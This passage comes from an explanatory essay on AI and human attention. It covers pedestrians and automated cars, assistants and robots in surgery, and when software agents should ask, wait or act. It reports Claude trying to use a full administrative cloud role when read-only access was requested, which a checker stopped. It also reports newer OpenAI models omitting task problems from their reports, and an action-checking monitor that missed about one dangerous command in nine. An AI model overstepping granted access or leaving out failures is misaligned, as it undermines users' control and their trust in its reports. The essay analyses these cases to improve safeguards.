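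The planner Adam Millard-Ball made a different argument about pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side would like to go first but both do badly if neither gives way. People usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose the car yields with probability y, crossing now is worth B to the pedestrian, and being hit would cost C. Crossing pays only if:

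yB > (1 − y)C, or y > C/(B + C)

If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian has to be about 99.999% sure that the car will yield before stepping out. Few human drivers inspire that much confidence, but Millard-Ball argues that once people know automated cars always yield, they can step out whenever they like. Automated cars would then be slow in busy streets, and some passengers might prefer a human driver who can still intimidate pedestrians. Cities might put up fences and police pedestrians more strictly, or accept that people on foot now have priority.

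A pedestrian could exploit such a car more effectively by looking at a phone. In a game of chicken, it helps to show that you can't give way, and a pedestrian who clearly hasn't noticed the car can't give way to it. If the planner slows down earlier for people on their phones, it also rewards people who only pretend to be distracted.

People's behavior so far partly fits the theory. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car seat costume and recorded how 67 people dealt with a car that seemed to have nobody at the wheel. Most interactions went smoothly. People had trouble mainly when the car moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross, and they generally didn't take advantage of the car. But they were encountering it for the first time, so they couldn't have learned that it would always stop. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore and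 colleagues describe people deliberately obstructing cars that appeared driverless, which they call "griefing". In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and men have stood in front of one to harass the woman inside.

These cases can be frightening for a passenger who cannot drive away. But most are pranks, protests or harassment, and there is little sign yet that pedestrians routinely step out in front of automated cars, as Millard-Ball predicts they will. That habit could still develop as the cars become common. His simplest model also leaves out some reasons for pedestrians to hold back. They can't be certain that the car has detected them, it may not be able to stop in time, and the driver behind it may be human.

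The argument also assumes that the pedestrian has noticed the car and worked out what it will do. Someone absorbed in a phone hasn't, so a car that yields less often would not teach that person to be careful in time. The car also can't reliably tell a distracted pedestrian from one who is pretending not to have seen it. Yielding to someone who is pretending delays its passengers by perhaps ten seconds, but failing to yield to someone who really hasn't looked could kill that person. Where pretending does hold up traffic, a city can add a signal or a crossing, though the car still has to brake for anyone who steps out against the signal.

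## How should an AI assistant behave while a surgeon operates?

Unlike a driver who misses a warning, a surgeon who misses something usually endangers the patient rather than themselves. The patient is under anesthesia and can't notice anything, so an AI assistant in the operating room has to protect the patient through a surgeon who may have no attention to spare.

### Who watches what, and which assistants are in use

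During keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon works with long instruments through small incisions and watches a monitor. An assistant holds the laparoscope, the camera that supplies the picture. A scrub nurse passes instruments and counts swabs, and an anesthesiologist tracks the patient's breathing and circulation. A circulating nurse, who is not sterile, adjusts equipment that the surgeon must not touch. So another person in the room may already be watching for a problem that the surgeon would miss.

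Surgeons use image overlays, which draw hidden anatomy or a planned path over their view. BONEZONE's *Allowing Surgeons to See Surgery in a Whole New Way* (2025) reports that US regulators cleared one for spine surgery that year. According to *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches*, a review of pituitary surgery, one team used overlays in 47 of 288 consecutive operations and another described 165 patients. Randomized trials have also tested overlays. *Augmented reality visualization in brain lesions* (Roethe, Rösler and colleagues, 2021) compared 39 brain lesions treated with an overlay in the microscope with 16 treated with ordinary navigation. *Augmented reality-enhanced navigation in endoscopic sinus surgery* (Linxweiler, Pillong and colleagues) tested an overlay in sinus operations.

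Camera-holding robots entered operating rooms in the 1990s, but the surgeon directs their movements. Systems that select the view automatically are still experimental.

Most AI alerts are at an earlier stage too. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that color safe and dangerous areas for cutting, and others that detect bleeding. Several such programs have run together during early clinical evaluations without malfunctioning, but researchers have tried predicting critical events only on recordings. *Augmented real‐time navigation with critical structure proximity alerts* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) studied warnings that an instrument is close to a critical structure at the base of the skull.

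Voice control of a camera robot is decades old, but assistants that interpret free speech are new. Zhou (2026), in *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms*, presents a design for an assistant that controls lights and other devices, but reports no trial in surgery. A robot that hands over instruments in response to the surgeon's gaze has reached the proof-of-concept stage, as described in *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse*.

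### What an overlay can hide

Hults and colleagues found four experiments on whether an overlay makes inattentional blindness more likely. Dixon's team ran two, and Marcus's and Hughes-Hallett's teams ran one each. All four included objects that the researchers had not mentioned to the participants.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Unexpected item | Missed without overlay | Missed with overlay |
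|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first | 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target in a model cadaver | Screw | 59% (10 of 17) | 93% (14 of 15) |
| | | Optic nerve hanging into the sinus | 59% (10 of 17) | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Dixon, second | 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees did a similar task | Screw | 40% (10 of 25), with guidance on a second monitor | 68% (17 of 25) |
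| | | Optic nerve hanging into the sinus | 100% (25 of 25), with guidance on a second monitor | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Marcus | 50 medical students and junior doctors used a probe to find an aneurysm in a model head | Surgical clip | 10% (1 of 10) with no guidance, 60% (6 of 10) with guidance on a separate screen | 67% (20 of 30), over three kinds of overlay |
| Hughes-Hallett | 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation | Swab at the edge of the picture | 71% (17 of 24) | 76% (37 of 49) |
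| | | Suture in the center | 8% (2 of 24) | 10% (5 of 49) |

In Dixon's first experiment, the overlay group steered more accurately, but only one of its 15 members noticed either item, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary view. Surgeons could steer accurately and still miss the screw because it was away from the target. The overlay outlined the arteries and optic nerves, so a surgeon could steer by the lines and had less reason to study the tissue between them. An overlay drawn from scans made before the operation also can't show a screw that someone drops during it.

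Covering things up can't be the only way an overlay makes people miss them, because in Marcus's experiment six of ten people missed the clip even when the guidance was on a separate screen and covered nothing. All the forms of guidance made people faster and more precise, so perhaps following guidance narrows attention wherever the guidance appears. Position may also matter. In Dixon's second experiment, more people missed the screw when the guidance lay over the picture than when it was on a second monitor, though the gap could be chance. The overlay didn't improve accuracy in that experiment, so the second monitor is the better choice.

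Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no real difference between overlays and the ordinary picture, but mental load had a large effect. Of the participants who had to count instrument movements, 92% missed the swab, compared with 53% of those who just watched. The team suspects that the overlays in Dixon's experiments did harm by adding work, because participants had to keep a tracked probe in a sensor's line of sight. If so, better tracking would remove much of the problem. But the participants in Hughes-Hallett's study were watching a video and not steering anything, so the overlay had little chance to absorb their attention.

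The miss rates are rough estimates. In Dixon's first experiment, only four of the 32 participants reported anything unusual when asked an open question, and others remembered an item only when asked about it by name. Two items were in view at once, so anyone who spotted one had a reason to look for more. In *Enhanced Surgeons*, Davis, Yoo and colleagues (2023) had 12 people without surgical training remove a marble "tumor" with the help of an overlay, and only one noticed a black plastic spider in the scene. Nobody did the task without the overlay, so this result provides little evidence about the overlay's effect.

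Results from patients don't settle the matter either. The pituitary review reports better orientation and high ratings from surgeons, but surgeons can't rate a system lower for hiding a finding they never noticed. A cautious design would show the overlay while the surgeon navigates, then remove it before any cut so that she has to look at the bare tissue. Letting her choose when to display the overlay may not be enough, since six of the ten people with an on-demand overlay in Marcus's experiment missed the clip.

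### A camera that anticipates the next target

Keyhole surgeons depend on someone else to point the camera. The camera assistant has to guess the surgeon's next target from the same picture the surgeon sees, and learns that a guess was wrong only when the surgeon corrects it aloud. Gu, Wang and colleagues built AffordView, a system intended to reduce these corrections (*Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, 2026).

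AffordView predicts the spot on the tissue where the instruments will act. Experienced surgeons agree on these spots but struggle to explain how they choose them, so Gu and colleagues took the correct spots from recordings of finished operations. Their software locates the instrument tip in each frame, tracks how the tissue shifts and stretches, and marks the same patch in earlier frames, before the instrument arrived. An image model then learns to predict the marked patch. The team trained it on frames in which the instrument was still relatively far from the target, so that it would not merely follow the instrument.

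AffordView crops the picture around the predicted spot and enlarges it by up to 1.67 times, without moving the laparoscope. The motion of the instruments determines when it zooms. At maximum zoom, the monitor shows 60% of the picture's width and height, or 36% of its area.

Gu and colleagues tracked the eyes of the surgeon and the camera assistant in 13 operations. The system's predicted spot was closer to the surgeon's gaze than the assistant's gaze was. The assistant's eyes trailed the surgeon's by about 0.2 seconds, while the prediction had almost no lag. The prediction did not consistently lead the surgeon's eyes, so the system anticipates the instruments and the camera but not the surgeon's attention. In a test on 124 recorded camera movements, a version trained on hysterectomies indicated the right direction just before the movement 95% of the time.

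Five surgeons then tested AffordView on patients in 12 pairs of gallbladder removals, with the same surgeon and camera assistant in both operations of a pair. Two monitors showed the ordinary view in one operation, and one of them showed the cropped view instead in the other. Gu and colleagues measured workload with a questionnaire, an electrode cap, pupil fluctuations and a count of spoken instructions to the assistant. Questionnaire scores were lower with AffordView. The pupil measure and the main brain-wave measure were also lower during the two dissection phases for which the team had trained the model. Surgeons gave an average of 2.9 fewer instructions in the first of these phases and 1.8 fewer in the second.

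The agreement between different measures is encouraging, but the surgeons knew which view they had, and their assistants had each done fewer than five operations. An experienced assistant would make fewer wrong guesses and leave less to improve. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether surgeons noticed less outside the target, and they warn against assuming that lower workload preserves vigilance. A hot instrument could touch the bowel in the 64% of the picture that the crop leaves out. The ordinary monitor would show it, but surgeons looked at the cropped monitor more during the phases when the system was most useful. A safer version would keep analyzing the whole picture and zoom out when something changed outside the crop.

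The team suggests connecting AffordView to a robotic laparoscope that could move by itself. A wrong prediction would then move a metal tube inside the patient, so the robot would need limits on force and distance that hold regardless of the prediction.

### If the system misreads a busy surgeon

AffordView works from the picture alone, but other researchers would like to add information about the surgeon's mental state. In *Unraveling the Connection*, Sharma and Krüger (2025) propose recording brain activity, eye movements, muscle activity and heartbeat in a virtual operating room to find out how workload affects a system's ability to recognize what the surgeon intends. They first presented the plan at a conference in 2023, and the 2025 paper contains no measurements. It is still unknown whether a heavier workload makes surgeons' intentions harder to recognize.

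A system plausibly misreads a surgeon's intentions more often when she is overloaded, since someone under pressure may move abruptly or break off a command halfway. The number of uncaught mistakes could rise even faster, because she may also notice fewer of them. Suppose the system misreads 5 of 100 intentions when she is calm and 20 of 100 when she is overloaded. If she catches 90% of the mistakes when calm but only half when overloaded, a fourfold rise in misreadings produces a twentyfold rise in uncaught ones, from 0.5 to 10 in 100.

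Sharma and Krüger suggest that a robot could respond to high workload by giving more support or changing its level of autonomy. If recognition is worst at those moments, it would be a mistake to give the robot more autonomy over any action that depends on guessing what the surgeon wants. The robot should wait for an explicit command before cutting, clipping or moving tissue. Otherwise, it should give only help that is useful whatever she plans next.

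*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that starts suctioning blood from the surgeon's view when a model estimates that the surgeon's workload is high. The researchers trained such models on data from eight people moving pegs with normal or inverted controls, and from ten people passing a needle with or without simulated bleeding. In the needle task, they labeled every recording with bleeding as high workload, so the model could have learned how people's eyes move when they see blood rather than when they are overloaded. The robot could instead detect blood directly from the camera image. Suction can pull in delicate tissue, so the surgeon needs a way to stop it instantly.

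### Interrupt, wait or tell someone else

Mascagni and colleagues write that a system in the operating room should deliver "the right information, at the right time, to the right stakeholder". An alert should interrupt the surgeon if waiting would do serious harm and only she can prevent it in time, as when a hot instrument is touching the bowel. A less urgent alert should interrupt her only if its benefit outweighs the harm of distracting her.

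Gallbladder surgery has a good example of an alert that can wait, but only briefly. Before cutting the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, the surgeon should expose them until she can identify both with certainty, a stage called the *critical view of safety*. Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits in which surgeons achieved this view in only 9% to 16% of operations. They also cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that traced 97% mainly to misperception, in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own. Software that finds the view incomplete need not interrupt the dissection, because the surgeon may still be working toward it. It should alert her when she asks for the clips, because she has just finished a step and has not yet done anything irreversible.

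Other messages can wait for a planned pause. In the StOP? protocol, which researchers in Bern developed, the surgeon stops to summarize progress, explain the next steps and invite concerns. An assistant could report its uncertain findings during that pause.

The assistant should send many messages to someone other than the surgeon first. It should tell the circulating nurse about a failing lamp, the scrub nurse about a missing swab, and the anesthesiologist about a fall in blood pressure. The anesthesiologist can then judge whether the surgeon needs to know at once. Each message also needs a deadline. If nobody has dealt with the missing swab when the surgeon is about to close the incision, the assistant has to tell her.

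Zhou's voice system already uses some of the information this requires. It filters its functions by the user's role, the connected devices and the phase of the operation. It starts listening after a wake word and classifies speech as a command or chatter. But its permission rules let anyone control devices, even a speaker whose role it doesn't know. To save time, it also starts carrying out tasks before the language model has finished its reply. Both choices are fine for dimming a lamp, but Zhou also lists operating tables and electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with electric current, among the devices to control. For those, the system should repeat the command and wait for confirmation.

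### A suspected bleed

A surgeon is freeing the gallbladder from the liver when the software detects a possible bleed at the lower left of the picture, away from her instruments. Mascagni and colleagues note that adverse events vary in appearance and occur in about 2% of operations. If serious bleeds alone were that common, a detector that caught 90% of them and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other operations would produce 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones per 100 operations. The alarm is therefore probably false, but it could signal a serious bleed.

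Delaying a bleeding alert does no harm if the alarm is false. If blood is oozing at 10 milliliters a minute, the patient loses 5 milliliters during a half-minute delay. An artery bleeding at 300 milliliters a minute would lose 150 in that time, and the blood would soon cover the source. The software can reasonably wait another second or two to analyze more video, but not until the surgeon reaches a convenient pause.

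An overlay shows the surgeon where to look, but she may miss it for the same reason she missed the blood. A solid patch of color would also cover the spot she needs to inspect, and in a cropped view the bleed may be off the screen. A small arrow at the edge of the picture is better, though still easy to overlook.

A surgeon can hear a spoken warning wherever she is looking. Saying "Possible bleed, lower left" takes about two seconds, but even an interruption that short can make people lose their place in a sequence of steps. She would also learn to ignore the warnings if there were more than five false alarms for each true one.

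The camera assistant is watching the same picture and can widen the view, check the spot and call for suction. This takes a few seconds but replaces an uncertain alarm with a human judgment. However, a novice might not recognize the bleed or might hesitate to speak up.

For a doubtful bleed, the system should first notify the surgical assistant and show an arrow at the edge of the surgeon's picture. If the assistant confirms the bleed or doesn't answer within five seconds, or if the red area grows, the system should speak to the surgeon. Even with the fast arterial bleed, the patient would lose only 25 milliliters of blood in those five seconds. If blood is visibly spurting, the system should skip the first step and alert the surgeon and anesthesiologist together. This order is a judgment that a hospital would have to test in simulation, particularly the five-second wait.

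### Why a robot holding tissue can't just let go or freeze

Whether a surgical robot can safely open its gripper depends on what it is holding. Opening it may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, even though an open gripper was the safe state in the Moscow chess accident.

| Robot's job | If it lets go | If it freezes | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the liver aside | The liver falls back over the surgeon's instruments | Breathing moves the liver against a rigid arm | Keep a gentle pull until a person takes over |
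| Clamping a blood vessel | The vessel bleeds | The clamp may tug on the vessel as the tissue moves | Keep the clamp closed and let the arm follow the tissue |
| Holding the camera | The surgeon loses the picture | The picture stays but no longer follows the work | Hold still until the assistant takes the camera |
| Applying suction | The loose tip can drop onto tissue | The tip may keep pulling tissue in | Turn off the suction, then hold still |

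Freezing a robotic arm is risky because the patient keeps moving. A gripper might pull with a force of 2 newtons on tissue that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimeter. If a breath moves the tissue 10 mm away, a rigid arm adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 newtons and doubles the pull. A robot that controls force instead would follow the tissue and keep the pull near 2 newtons. It also needs a limit on how far it can move, because if the tissue tears, the force drops, and the robot would widen the tear by pulling to restore the force.

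A surgical robot's arm passes through an incision. If the operating table tilts while the arm stays still, the arm presses against the edge of the incision. A voice assistant must therefore not tilt the table until the robot is detached or can move with the table.

When something goes wrong, the robot should normally switch off any cutting or heating first, then keep holding the tissue with limited force and ask the surgical assistant to take over. It should release the tissue only after a person has confirmed that it is secure. Because the software itself may have failed, the force limit has to work without it, and staff need a way to open the gripper by hand.

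### The risk of staying quiet

Surgeons might reasonably object to an assistant that decides what they don't need to hear, because they are responsible for the patient and can't ask about a danger they haven't noticed. The surgeons who cut the wrong duct mostly believed they had identified the right one, so an assistant that waited for their questions would not have helped them.

The objection is right about irreversible steps. If the software has evidence that the next cut is in the wrong place, it should warn the surgeon first, however absorbed the surgeon is. It should do so even if a junior assistant has already dismissed the warning, because juniors may defer to a surgeon who seems certain.

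Most other findings are less urgent, and the assistant can hold one back for two minutes without concealing it. The surgeon can agree before the operation on what may interrupt her, what goes to her team and what waits for a pause. A list of held messages on a side screen would let anyone check what is waiting, and the team could review the list afterward for anything that should have come sooner.

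Telling a surgeon everything would not make her better informed. In Hughes-Hallett's experiment, about half of the participants missed a swab, and nine in ten missed it when they were counting instrument movements. A stream of minor alerts might occupy a surgeon similarly, making her more likely to miss whatever the software had failed to detect.

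## When should a software agent ask a busy user, wait or go ahead?

In an operating room, an assistant that shouldn't disturb the surgeon can often tell someone else, but a software agent usually has only its user to tell. When the writer in the first section asks an agent to clear out her old files, only she knows which folders she still needs. If the agent is unsure about a folder, it can delete the folder anyway, interrupt her, or leave the folder alone until she has finished writing.

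### Act, ask or do nothing

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out how a program could make a similar choice. His example was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email program Outlook. It read each message the user opened, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar at the right place. The expected value of acting is:

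p × (value of help that is wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of help that is not wanted)

A matching sum gives the expected value of doing nothing. Let b be what the user gains from wanted help, and h what they lose from unwanted help, each compared with the program doing nothing. The two sums are then equal at:

p* = h / (h + b)

If an unwanted calendar window is as annoying as a wanted one is useful, the program should act when the probability that the user wants the window is above 50%. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task. If that makes the harm of an unwanted window four times the benefit of a wanted one, the threshold rises to 80%.

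Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the help, because answering takes effort, but better than acting if they don't. So there are normally two thresholds for p, the probability that the user wants the help. The program does nothing when p is below the lower threshold, asks when p is between the two and acts when p is above the higher one.

The range of p in which asking is best shrinks as the user becomes more absorbed. Suppose b is 1, h is 4 and the burden of answering a question is 0.2. Asking is then best for any p between 20% and 95%. If the burden is 0.9, asking is never best, and the program should act when p is above 80% and otherwise do nothing.

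If the user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut withdrew it and did nothing. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar for the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz studied how long several users read a message before they wanted the calendar, and used the results to delay LookOut's offers. He doesn't report an experiment comparing his rule with a simpler one.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of p, which is hard to get. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that follow someone's computer activity and offer help. One model, Qwen3-8B, almost never missed a chance to help, but an automatic judge approved only 15% of its offers. Adding a small separate program to decide when the model should offer help raised the approval rate to 57%.

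### When the user answers without reading

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar. An agent that deletes files can do more damage, and a busy user may approve the deletion without reading the question. The next example covers both problems with invented numbers and adds the option of waiting until the user is free.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that deleting a folder is a mistake, and a mistake means a loss of 50. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. Waiting has a loss of 4 from the delay and the small effort of answering later, when the writer will reliably spot a mistake. Asking now has a loss of 3 from the interruption but prevents 90% of mistakes, so its total expected loss is 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5, which makes it the best choice.

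Now suppose she is in the middle of a difficult paragraph. The harm from interrupting her is 8, and because she hardly reads the question, asking prevents only 30% of mistakes. The total harm from asking now is 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 11.5, and waiting is best.

| Situation | Go ahead | Wait | Ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can answer properly | 5 | 4 | **3.5** |
| She is absorbed | 5 | **4** | 11.5 |
| She is absorbed, but the agent can undo a mistake | **1** | 4 | 8.7 |

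In the last row, the agent moves the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it, which reduces the loss from a mistake to 10. Going ahead is then clearly best, with a loss of 1. It would still be best if she were free to answer, since even a good question would carry a loss of 3.1.

Asking is better than going ahead only if the question prevents more harm than it causes. The absorbed writer is unlikely to read the question, so asking prevents only 30% of an expected loss of 5, which is 1.5. Even if the interruption caused a loss of only 3, as it did when she could answer properly, going ahead would be better than asking.

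The result is sensitive to the estimates. If she will be busy for twice as long and the loss from the delay is 8, going ahead with a permanent deletion is better, because its expected loss is 5. But if the true chance of a mistake is 20% instead of 10%, the expected loss from going ahead is 10. An agent's estimate could easily be wrong by that much, so a designer should not let it delete things permanently because of a small difference in expected loss. The calculation also has to include harm to other people, such as a colleague who needs the folder.

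### A budget for questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited how many questions an agent could ask. They tested eight language models as customer-service agents in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Each agent had an *interruption budget* of one, two or three questions per task. Identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules required did not count toward it.

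They measured the burden on the user with an attention cost, which adds up the following amount for every question:

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is the likely value of the answer, from 0 to 10. Another language model gives both scores. A clear question about a preference that only the customer knows might have an r of 16 and a v of 9, for a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. An equally clear request to confirm the customer's only order might have a v of 1, because the agent could have looked up the answer, for a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

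| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The baseline is agents that could ask without limit, which scored 49 out of 100 for completing the tasks. The third column makes the budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing would have scored about 35. Agents limited to one question kept only half of what unlimited asking adds to the score. Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the demand on users' attention by 16%, so a firm limit works much better than an instruction.

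Zhang and colleagues then had each agent check its questions against a memory of what the user had already said. The agent could ask the question, replace it with a better one or drop it. This cut the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward, and the questions it removed were mostly of low value. The same check without the memory made the agents' questions worse. Even with the memory, the agents sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for things the shopper wanted, so they didn't ask about them.

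These results are more useful for deciding what to ask than when to ask it. A language model played the users, who had no primary task, so a question would be no more disruptive at one moment than at another. Tang, Tang and colleagues also found in *ProAgentBench* (2026) that language models imitate the timing of real computer use poorly. People took part only as judges. Two annotators read pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. That supports the formula as a measure of how tedious questions are, but the annotators were not interrupted themselves.

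A budget can also be dangerous if the agent goes ahead once it runs out of questions, as the agents in this study did. An agent clearing out files might use its three questions on folder names and then permanently delete a folder without asking. The limit should apply only to questions about convenience. When an irreversible step needs an answer from the user, the agent should ask and wait, even if it has no questions left.

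### Why a click on "Allow" is weak evidence

Many agents ask permission before each action that could do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the company's programming agent does this, people get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are for routine, harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test what people do when a command is clearly dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to show a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The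 refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

An approval is good evidence of consent only if the user would have refused an action they didn't want. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user approves 97% of all commands and 86% of dangerous ones. An approved command then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous. Late in a session, when the user approves 95% of dangerous commands, the chance is about 1 in 1,020. If the user refused nine in ten dangerous commands, it would be about 1 in 10,000. The record of approvals would look almost the same in all three cases.

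Developers can predict that users will click "yes" without reading, so they can't reasonably treat the click as shifting responsibility to the user. Frequent approval requests can also lead users to turn them off, which removes the protection altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

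Anthropic's alternative is a second AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding a person to the checker would have caught hardly any more.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that routine permission requests protect people poorly. It doesn't show that the checker is a sufficient safeguard, because the checker missed one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. After the checker blocks the agent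 three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Stopping would be safer if the user is absorbed in something else.

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Part of the difference may be that plans more often contain something to disagree with. But a plan also comes before the user has turned to other work, and it describes the job in terms the user can judge. The writer may not know whether a command is safe, but she can see at once that a plan to delete everything from 2024 would delete her tax records.

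### Leaving the agent and coming back

A busy user also needs to be able to forget about the agent and return to it without much effort. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, propose a design for this, with three ways to deal with a task that is running in the background:

- **Delegate:** the user states or changes the goal in words, such as "clear out everything older than 2020".
- **Adjust:** the user changes something with a button or slider, such as pausing the work.
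- **Check:** the user looks at the current state, such as "waiting for you: three folders", without giving any instruction.

All three use the same stored record of the task, which contains its goal, limits, current state, available actions and history. The writer therefore doesn't have to reread a conversation to find out what has happened. If the agent has a question that can wait, it saves the question with the task until she returns.

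Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet, which shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. After three seconds without activity, the label fades until it is partly transparent. A question also appears at the edge, without moving the cursor out of the user's document, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it.

This avoids covering the unfinished sentence with a pop-up, but a quiet question is easy to miss. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how prominent a request should be, especially when several tasks need attention. They report no study with users, so it is still untested whether people notice a blocked task in time or find it easier to return. Their examples, such as playing music and showing the time in two cities, also involve little risk.

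Pu and colleagues, whose interviews showed how hard it is to forget about a running agent, tested a different design. They built Sidecar, a side chat for waits of a minute or two. It shows choices the agent has made without instructions, such as a formula it picked, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss these in the chat, which cannot change the agent's work. Sixteen people at a large technology company used agents to make videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without.

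Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Their median rating of how fragmented their attention was fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. Six people discovered choices they didn't want while they could still stop the agent. But the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

That may be a good exchange for someone whose main work is the video the agent is making, as it was for these participants. For the writer, the agent's work is secondary, and frequent suggestions about folder names would distract her from her report. She would be better off with a short list of the agent's choices when she has finished. Pu and colleagues' experiment measured attention to the agent's task, so it can't show whether Sidecar would help or harm someone doing something else.

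### Safe defaults for an absent user

A software agent, like a robot arm, can keep to limits that don't depend on the user's attention.

One such limit is to *prepare a draft instead of sending*. A draft email can wait in a folder until the user has time to check it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent write code without asking but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A short delay in which the user can cancel sending gives much weaker protection. It works for someone who notices a typo right after pressing send, but the writer may not look at her notifications for an hour.

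*Undo* lets the agent keep working, as long as the user finds any mistake in time. In the earlier example, the loss from a mistake is 10 if she finds it in time and 50 if she doesn't. If she has a 70% chance of finding it, the average loss from a mistake is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22. The expected loss from going ahead is then 2.2, which is still less than from waiting. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss from going ahead is 4.2, and waiting is slightly better. The recovery period should therefore be much longer than the user is likely to be away, and the agent should tell them when it ends. The agent also has to check that undo works. Anthropic's checker, for example, looks for unsaved changes to code before a command that could discard them.

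*Narrow permissions* limit the damage when the agent misjudges what the user wants. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic checker stopped it. If Claude had lacked the power to grant that role, nobody would have needed to catch the mistake. An agent that clears out old files needs access to the folders it is clearing, but not to the writer's email or backups.

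An agent should group questions that can wait and ask them when the user finishes a step in their own work. Jin and colleagues warn that grouping can delay an urgent decision, so each question needs a deadline, and the agent should interrupt the user with an urgent one rather than hold it with the rest. Grouping also tempts designers to offer an "approve all" button, which would again let users approve without reading. The agent should instead put the question with the worst possible consequences first and let the user answer each one separately.

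*An agent should never treat silence as consent.* A message such as "I'll delete these in ten minutes unless you object" protects only a user who sees it. Similarly, Jin and colleagues point out that when a system learns from its users, an ignored notification doesn't necessarily mean the user wants fewer of them. The user may not have seen it.

An agent can still do some work without an answer. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in the programming tool Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This is compatible with the rule about silence as long as the work falls within the original request and the user can reverse it, because the user's permission then comes from that request rather than from failing to object. But the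 model may misjudge which decisions are consequential, so its access permissions should prevent the most harmful actions whatever it decides.

The agent also has to leave things in a safe state while it waits. If it stops to ask after moving half of a set of linked files, the documents that use them may no longer open. It should finish the move or put the files back before asking.

### Reports that put problems first

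Someone who has been away knows only what the agent reports and what they happen to check, so a report that leaves out a problem can do as much harm as the problem itself. If the agent couldn't find a folder's backup and doesn't say so, the user may delete the original the next day, assuming the backup exists.

A model can evidently get better at its work without getting better at reporting what it couldn't do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they were more likely to leave out of their reports a problem that had hindered the task, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex make such omissions much rarer.

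A good report begins with what went wrong and what the user has to decide. For the writer's files, it might read:

> I could not open two of the 40 folders, so they are still in place. One more needs a decision by Friday because it contains contracts that may still be in force. I moved the other 37 to "Old files", where you can restore them until 31 January. I assumed that "old" meant unchanged since 2020.

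If she reads only the first two sentences before going back to work, she still learns about everything that needs her attention. She might stop reading before she reached the contracts if the report began with the 37 successes. The last sentence also matters, because a wrong assumption about what "old" means could affect every folder.

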